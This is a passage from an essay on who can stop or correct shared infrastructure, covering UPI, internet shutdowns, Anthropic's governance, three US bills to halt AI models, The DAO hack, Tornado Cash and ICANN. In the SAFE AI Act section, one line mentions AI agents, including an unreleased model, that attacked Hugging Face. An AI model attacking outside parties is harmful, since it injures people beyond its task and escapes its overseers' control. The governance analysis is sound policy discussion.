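India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money by phone between accounts at different banks within seconds. It handled about 21.6 billion payments in December 2025. UPI is one of the best arguments for public infrastructure, although it is only partly public. The central bank regulates it, and the National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by banks, operates it. Most customers see only a private app. In late 2025, PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled about 45 per cent of payments and Google Pay about 35 per cent.

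This division lets the authorities stop one company without interrupting payments. In January 2024 the central bank ordered Paytm Payments Bank to stop accepting deposits because it had repeatedly broken the rules. The bank supported one of the country's most popular payment apps, so NPCI let the app connect to UPI through four other banks, and its users could go on paying. This was an unusually clean recovery by the four tests of regained control, because the regulator stopped the bank's misconduct and removed its cause while customers kept their service.

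NPCI has had less success in limiting the apps' size. In 2020 it announced that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments, then twice gave the largest apps more time, most recently until the end of 2026. At their late-2025 shares, PhonePe and Google Pay would together have to give up about 20 percentage points, or more than 4 billion payments a month. NPCI could enforce the limit by blocking payments, but that would punish users for choosing a popular app. The delay has made the largest apps' shares harder to reduce, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

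When one operator runs a payment system, a single failure can also disrupt the whole system. On 12 April 2025, India's UPI was disrupted for several hours after some banks' computers flooded it with requests to check whether payments had gone through. But NPCI, which operates UPI, could correct the cause by ordering every bank to limit such requests.

Indian authorities regulate payments effectively, but they also shut down the internet that digital payments need, and shopkeepers who take payment by phone lose sales. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including blocks on single platforms. This was a record at the time. Myanmar had 85 and India had 84. Governments usually say the shutdowns are meant to keep public order or prevent cheating in exams.

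Governments can usually shut down a network by ordering its operators to do so, because the operators need a licence to stay in business. In January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main providers disconnected almost the whole country from the internet within minutes. Vodafone said it was obliged to comply with the government's order. Private ownership did not prevent the shutdown, because the state could give orders to every owner at once.

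Courts have helped somewhat more. India cut off phones and the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. The government then restored slow mobile connections, but full-speed service did not return until February 2021, about 18 months after the shutdown began. Courts can therefore restrain a government, as supporters of public control argue, but people may have to live without the service for a long time first.

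### Who controls an AI company

An AI company may soon be able to cut off as many businesses as a cloud or payment provider can, so it matters who can overrule its managers. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

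Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that a majority of the founders decides how to use these votes, which are enough to elect three directors. Four founders could therefore outvote all other shareholders on general matters. If the founders can't form a majority, the special share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The founders lose this power once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

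A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove most of Anthropic's board. Its job is to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. Its members, who include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, choose their own successors. The trust can also stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). If the trust nominates one designated director, or dismisses that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let the employees vote.

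Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors put the company's mission ahead of profit without losing a shareholder lawsuit over it. This makes it easier for the board to stop a profitable but dangerous model, though it does not require the board to do so.

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but its majority depends on filling those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when one of the four was vacant. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie. loops also notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check how the trust could be dissolved.

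Formal power to remove a chief executive may also fail when used. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which was legally free to act against investors' wishes, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Anthropic's trust could meet the same resistance. The employees' vote would give them a formal say on one seat, but they could still threaten to resign over the others.

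Neither the trust nor the founders answer to the people who use Claude. Users can switch to a competitor if one offers a comparable model and their software does not depend too heavily on Claude. People who never use Claude but could be harmed by a mistake have to rely on the government.

### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had published three major proposals for governing the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

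| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must do before release | Follow its own safety framework, with no binding federal safety standards | Get the government's approval | Meet safety standards that the government sets |
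| Distinctive power | Blocks dangerous models | Withholds a licence | Limits how fast capabilities grow, and requires human oversight |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until officials approve it, whereas under the other two, a developer can release a model unless officials act to block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates the risk of allowing release by default in its critique of another framework, which would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. If the agency could finish four evaluations in time and companies submitted ten models, six would be released without a completed evaluation.

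Licensing has the opposite weakness, because a short-staffed or hostile agency could hold back a harmless model indefinitely. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. A statute would at least give companies written rules to cite in court.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, in which a new official would license the independent testers and receive reports of serious incidents, including loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that this version would also have overridden some state laws. The revised bill would not override stricter state laws, so states could still act if federal officials don't.

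The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Officials could also limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, a power that the AI Kill Switch Act would give to Homeland Security instead. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

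The draft's sponsors also want to limit this power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes the emergency authority as targeted at serious and immediate danger. Government evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal about it. That knowledge would help officials stop the right system, but it could also help a vindictive administration put pressure on the company's owners. How well the courts could prevent such pressure would depend on how quickly they heard the company's appeal.

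### Publicly owned AI and European digital sovereignty

A government could also build its own AI systems as a public option, in Rahman's sense. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are open to everyone. The same month, California passed a law to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, though private companies would own and run much of them.

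Public models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and governments would struggle to match the largest companies' spending. But a public model can be a useful fallback even if few people prefer it. A hospital that could switch to a slower public system would lose less if its supplier cut it off, much as an agency with a trained team can manage without AI. The fallback works only if the hospital has tried it beforehand.

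Because anyone can download Apertus, no foreign government can cut off its users, but the Swiss cannot recall it either.

European governments have similar worries about the rest of their computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. In June 2025 a French senator asked an executive of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. Supporters of *digital sovereignty* want Europe to be able to run its essential systems without another country's permission.

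They have tried two approaches. The cheaper one is to keep the American supplier but separate its European operations. Amazon opened a cloud of this kind in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own European staff and management. This makes a sudden disconnection harder, but American law still applies to the parent company. The other approach is to replace the supplier. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 email accounts from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025, and is replacing its office programs too. The state can now change suppliers and keep the software, but it had to retrain its staff and has more responsibility for security.

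Digital sovereignty gives the power to shut off infrastructure to a government closer to the people who use it, but that government may or may not use the power well. Russia also described a 2019 law as a matter of sovereignty, and that law lets the state filter the country's internet and cut it off from the rest of the world. Whether this control makes people safer depends on who can refuse an order to use it and who can remove the official who gives the order.

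| Arrangement | Who could order a stop | Who could refuse | Who could remove the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX, or the US government | SpaceX, unless the law compels it | In practice nobody but Musk, who controls most of SpaceX's votes |
| Microsoft's services to the court | Microsoft, or the US government through sanctions | Microsoft, if it wins in court | Microsoft's board and shareholders, or American voters |
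| UPI | NPCI or the central bank | Banks and apps, only through the courts | NPCI's member banks, or the Indian government |
| Internet shutdown in India | Senior national or state officials | Courts, while operators risk their licences | Elected ministers, whom voters can replace |
| Anthropic's models | The company's managers or board | Employees, by resigning or refusing to work | The trust for most directors, and the founders for three |
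| The three US bills | The Commerce Department | Developers, if they win in court | The president, whom voters can replace |
| Publicly owned AI | The public body that runs it, except for downloaded copies | Anyone who holds a copy | The government that funds it |
| A European cloud with an American owner | Its managers, or a government with power over them | The European staff, if local law protects them | The American parent company |

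Voters can remove a president only every four years, and shareholders usually meet once a year, so neither can do much during an emergency. Only someone who can refuse an order can stop a mistaken shutdown in time, but that person can also delay a shutdown that people urgently need. An order to stop a rogue AI may have to take effect before any appeal. But a government that wants to cut off a whole country's internet access should have to convince a court first, because the people cut off also lose their main way of objecting.

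## Networks that no one operates

Some engineers do not want to depend on courts to stop a government from shutting down a network, so they build networks that no one can shut down. These networks use *distributed control*, in which many independent parties run a system under shared rules and none can change it alone.

Blockchains are the purest examples. A blockchain is a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. One of the largest, Ethereum, also stores programs called *smart contracts*, which hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. It works roughly like this:

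1. A user signs a transaction with a secret key and sends it to the network.
2. One computer gathers recent transactions into a block and proposes it to the others. Until 2022 *miners* competed for this role by solving puzzles. Now *validators*, who put down a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency, take turns.
3. Every other computer checks the block and rejects it if it breaks a rule, whoever proposed it.
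4. The computers add valid blocks to their copies of the record.

Developers can propose new rules by publishing new software, but the owner of each computer decides whether to install it. A *soft fork* makes the rules stricter, so computers with the old software still accept the new blocks. A *hard fork* allows something the old rules forbid, so computers with the old software reject the new blocks. If enough owners refuse to upgrade, the network splits in two.

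### The case for sharing control

The best evidence that people can manage something together without a single authority predates computers. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people preserving shared resources without a government or private owner in charge, though many economists had expected users to ruin them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and for centuries it prevented overgrazing.

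Ostrom found eight principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share. Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence largely supported the principles. Public blockchains follow only some of them.

| Ostrom's principle | How far a public blockchain follows it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Anyone can join |
| Rules that suit local conditions | The basic rules are the same for everyone |
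| Users help to change the rules | Owners of computers choose their software, but ordinary users have less say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Every computer checks every block |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Validators can lose part of their deposit, but thieves face no penalty |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | This depends on the country |
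| Small groups organised within larger ones | Programs can add rules of their own |

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, made a more recent case for sharing control in a 2023 essay. He argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, and called this approach *d/acc*, where the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". He reasoned that when attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may later turn on them, so making defence easier lets them protect themselves and keep power spread out.

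Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough against advanced AI. In 2025 he suggested that large AI chips should run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. Nitzberg proposed similar chips, but in Buterin's scheme the same signatures would apply to every chip in the world, so nobody could use them to switch off a rival and keep their own machines running. Withholding the signatures to stop one dangerous data centre would also shut down AI systems in hospitals elsewhere.

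### Rules as a form of control

In *Protocol* (2004), the media theorist Alexander Galloway argues that a network's technical rules exercise control even when the network has no central authority. People on the internet can send each other anything they like, but only in the format the rules require, and a computer that ignores the format can't connect.

He compares two ways a town can slow traffic. It can set a speed limit and have police enforce it, or it can install speed bumps. Drivers can disobey the limit, but they slow down for the bumps out of self-interest. Rules built into a network work like the bumps. Users rarely experience them as orders, so they rarely ask who chose them.

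Galloway also pointed out that the internet combines two opposite designs. Data can travel by many routes, but the system that translates website names into numerical addresses is a hierarchy. He wrote that whoever controlled the top of the hierarchy could make China vanish from the internet within a day.

His argument is a useful correction, but it stretches the word "control". Chin and colleagues define control as requiring someone who sets goals, and a rule has no goals. The people who write the rules do have goals, as do those who can get others to adopt a change, and Ethereum's users learned who these people were in 2016.

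### The DAO

That spring, developers at the German company Slock.it launched The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether and voted on which projects to support. By 26 May the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) put this at 16 per cent of all the ether in existence and warned that the voting rules gave investors reasons not to vote honestly.

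The attack used a different flaw. An investor who wanted to leave could split off into a "child" copy of the fund and take their ether along. The program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker made the program start a new split before finishing the previous one. If the balance was 100 ether and the attacker made the request 20 times, the program would pay out 2,000.

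The developers learned of this type of flaw by 12 June, according to WithSecure (2016), but one of the fund's creators wrote that The DAO was not at risk. On 17 June the attacker took nearly a third of the fund, 3.6 million ether then worth about $53 million.

Nobody could stop the program because it had no off switch and, as Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) explains, could not easily be updated. Replacing the code in a child fund took at least seven days. But the rules also delayed the attacker, who had to leave the ether in the child fund for 27 days. This gave the defenders almost four weeks, and they tried three things.

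A group of friendly hackers used the same flaw as the attacker to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Fortune (2016) calls the effort partially successful, since it could not recover the ether the attacker had already taken.

Under a proposed **soft fork**, miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of the fund or its copies. Szilágyi's *DAO Wars* (2016) put the option to Ethereum's users, and several large mining pools, groups of miners who work together, let their members vote on it (ForkLog, *Ethereum Soft Fork Voting Commences*, 2016). Researchers then found that the change would let anyone overload the network, because a miner would have to run a transaction to discover that it was forbidden and could not charge for the work (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016). The developers dropped the plan.

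A hard fork would use new software to move the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it, although no existing rule allowed this. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, nor any other single body could decide whether to do this. The developers looked instead to an online poll that weighted each vote by the amount of ether the voter held. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87 per cent support, but voters held only about 5.5 per cent of all ether, so those in favour held less than 5 per cent.

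On 20 July 2016 the new software moved about 12 million ether into the recovery contract. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 per cent of miners supported the fork. The fork changed the outcome of the theft without undoing other people's transactions from the weeks since.

### Who regained control

A minority kept running the old software, and their network became Ethereum Classic. They argued that a blockchain is worthless if its users can overturn a valid transaction whenever enough of them dislike it. *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* also calls the poll "unrepresentative".

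A letter purportedly from the attacker made a similar argument. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" (Fortune, 2016). Courts still struggle with such claims. In November 2026 a US judge acquitted two brothers of wire fraud over a $25 million exploit on Ethereum. Prosecutors had failed to prove a material misrepresentation, according to Basis Desk's *Judge Clears Peraire-Bueno Brothers in $25M Ethereum Wire Fraud Case* (2026).

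The hard fork did well on the first three tests of regained control. Investors could get their ether back, the faulty fund was gone and Ethereum kept working, though other contracts could still contain the same kind of flaw. The result of the fourth test, whether people can set a new course, depends on which people are meant. The investors could not have changed the rules themselves. Developers wrote the new software and made the fork its default setting, and a few large mining pools had most of the computing power. Todd complained in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* of pressure from Ethereum's developers, including Buterin. Buterin was not neutral, because he was also one of the "curators" who vetted proposals for The DAO.

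Nobody could force the minority to accept the result. Citizens of a state rarely have that protection, but it was weaker than it seemed. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the foundation would put its resources into the new chain. The minority's chain, Ethereum Classic, had much less computing power to defend it, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers rented enough to rewrite parts of its history and spend the same coins twice.

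Ethereum's users have not repeated the rescue. In November 2017 someone accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of other contracts relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to recover it with a hard fork failed. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for another fork, but developers explained that it was no longer practical. There was no 27-day delay this time, so the hackers began moving the ether at once. By then so many services also depended on one another's transactions that undoing some would have harmed people uninvolved in the theft.

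### A program whose makers gave up control

Unlike the developers of The DAO, who had failed to give themselves a way to intervene, the developers of Tornado Cash had one and deliberately destroyed it.

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a set of programs on Ethereum that hide where money came from. Anyone can read the blockchain, so a person who knows your address can see every payment you make from it. A user of the mixer deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. The code lets them later withdraw 100 ether to a new address, and observers cannot tell which deposit it came from. One of the users who later sued had donated to Ukraine this way because he feared Russian hackers, but criminals also use the mixer.

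The developers launched the mixer in 2019 and at first could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 programs, including the pools, became impossible for anyone to change or remove.

This protected users from a later takeover. In May 2023 an attacker tricked the holders of Tornado Cash's voting tokens into passing a proposal with hidden code that gave him more votes than everyone else combined. He could take the tokens that voters had locked up, but not the ether in the pools.

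It also left the authorities with nobody to give an order to. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. U.S. Treasury (2022) stated that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Analysts at the company Elliptic thought $7 billion was closer to the total of all deposits and that about $1.5 billion came from crime.

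The sanctions led websites that gave easy access to the mixer to go offline, and many of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out the mixer's transactions. By November 2022 such companies supplied about 79 per cent of blocks. But a transaction needs to be included in only one block. If 21 per cent of blocks can include it and a new block appears every 12 seconds, the average wait is 12/0.21, or about 57 seconds. Even if 99 per cent of blocks had excluded the mixer, the average wait would have been only 20 minutes. To stop the mixer completely, most validators would also have had to reject any block that included its transactions, as in the soft fork of 2016.

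### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions and won on appeal in November 2024. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, set out the court's reasoning:

1. The law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
2. In ordinary language, property is something a person can own. An owner has at least some control over it, usually including the right to keep others out.
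3. Nobody can change the pools, remove them or keep anyone from using them. Even under the sanctions, North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.
4. The pools are therefore not property, and the Treasury could not sanction them.

The Treasury replied that its regulations count contracts and services as property. The court held that the pools are not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and there is no one on the other side when someone uses a pool. It also held that they are not services, because a service involves human effort and the pools are only tools for providing one. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone who walks past, but Willett answered that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it.

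The reasoning fits the text of a 1977 law, but it means that a harmful program can be sanctioned only if someone controls it, so developers who want to avoid sanctions have a reason to give up the power they would need to fix a mistake. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation instead requires such programs to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". Willett admitted that uncontrollable technology has real downsides and left it to Congress to change the law.

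The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list (Blockhead, 2025). In April a Texas judge barred the Treasury from enforcing the earlier sanctions.

### The developers in court

Prosecutors pursued the people who built the mixer because they could not stop the program. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. According to Blockworks, the court found that he had knowingly accepted a significant chance that people would deposit stolen ether. He left detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal, and the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that the appeal may be heard in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who cannot change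 a program should be responsible forever for what other people do with it.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a third founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025). Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

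Storm's conviction is compatible with the *Van Loon* ruling because the two concern different parts of Tornado Cash. The founders had given up control of the pools, but according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), they still paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits. People could also change the website and the list of paid intermediaries. De Boer's question is harder to answer for a developer who publishes a program, keeps no part of it and earns nothing. Punishing that person might deter others from releasing similar programs, but it would not stop the existing one, just as arresting a worm's creator does not remove its copies.

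### The internet's naming system

Most distributed systems still have a coordinator. The internet's naming system needs one because two websites cannot use the same name. Since 1998 a non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), has coordinated the list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. It used to do so under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change to the list. Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

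In 2014 the department offered to give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments spent two years agreeing on a plan. Four American states sued to block it, but a judge refused to stop it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

| What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The US government no longer approves changes to the list | ICANN is still subject to American and Californian law |
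| Groups representing different kinds of users can reject ICANN's budget or remove its board | The American company Verisign still publishes the list, now under a contract with ICANN |
| Governments advise ICANN but cannot give it orders | Independent organisations still run the root servers that distribute the list |

Two later decisions tested the arrangement. In late February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation with the most influence over the list, to withdraw Russia's domains, including .ru. The request was close to Galloway's example of making China vanish. ICANN refused, saying that its role was to keep the internet working and that it did not take sides. The other decision shows that outside pressure still matters. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private investment firm, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to.

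Russia, China and some other countries have long wanted governments to have more authority over the internet. The UN General Assembly reviewed internet governance in December 2025 and supported the existing approach, in which governments share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses policy but cannot make binding decisions, became a permanent UN body. ICANN kept its role, and the next full review is due in 2035.

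### How distributed these networks are

The protection that distributed control offers depends on how many independent parties actually share it. Adem Efe Gencer and colleagues measured this for Bitcoin and Ethereum in 2018, and several companies have since examined other parts of such networks.

| What they measured | Result | What the largest parties could do together |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining (Gencer and colleagues, 2018) | The top four miners had more than half the computing power | Block or reverse transactions |
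| Ethereum mining (Gencer and colleagues, 2018) | The top three had 61 per cent | The same |
| Bitcoin's internet traffic (Trail of Bits, 2022) | Three internet providers carried 60 per cent | Delay or drop messages |
| Votes in ten large DAOs (Chainalysis, 2022) | Fewer than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the votes | Pass almost any proposal |

These figures partly overstate the danger. Most of the "miners" were pools, whose members can leave. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly reached half of Bitcoin's computing power, and many members left within days. Large holders also lose money if an attack destroys confidence in a currency. But that risk did not stop one person from taking over the Build Finance DAO in 2022 by gathering enough tokens to win a vote, then selling off its assets.

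Ethereum's current system allocates votes by deposits of ether instead of computing power. Validators with more than a third of the deposits can stop the network from finalising blocks, the step that makes blocks practically impossible to reverse. In November 2026 the company Bitmine held 4.97 per cent of all circulating ether, according to Basis Desk. If validators had deposited 30 per cent of all ether, including Bitmine's whole holding, the company would have about a sixth of the votes.

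Independent owners can also fail together if they all run the same software. In December 2025 a bug in Prysm, one of several programs that validators use, cut participation to about 75 per cent, not far above the two-thirds that Ethereum needs to finalise blocks. The network kept going because most validators were running something else. If the bug had been in the most popular program, the network would probably have stopped finalising blocks.

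### What prevents capture also prevents quick correction

When a change needs many people's agreement, an attacker has to win over many people to seize the system, but so does anyone who wants to repair it. Suppose ten organisations each hold a key to an emergency switch. An attacker has a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of any one of them, and each has a 50 per cent chance of responding to a real emergency within an hour. If these chances are independent, the result depends on how many keys the switch needs:

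| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that enough respond within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 95% |
| 7 of 10 | About 1 in 110,000 | 17% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |

A single operator with the only key would have a 10 per cent chance of being captured and a 50 per cent chance of responding. Requiring three keys out of ten is better on both measures, so sharing control does not always make correction slower. Each key required beyond three further reduces the risk of capture but slows the response. The advantage disappears if the organisations are not independent. If one company secretly owned three of them, an attacker who took over that company would have enough keys.

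Smaller networks can respond faster. In May 2025 thieves took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui had just over 100 validators, and within hours they agreed to ignore transactions from the thieves' accounts, which froze about $162 million. They later voted to return the frozen money. Critics pointed out that validators who could freeze a thief's money could freeze anyone's.

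After the attack on The DAO, a post on Hacking Distributed argued that smart contracts need "escape hatches". Several newer networks have them. Arbitrum, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records them there, has an elected council of 12 people, any nine of whom can change its software immediately in an emergency. Such a council can make mistakes or come under pressure from a government, but its members can later vote to give up the power. Developers who start without an escape hatch may be unable to add one later, and those who remove one, as Tornado Cash's developers did in 2020, cannot restore it.
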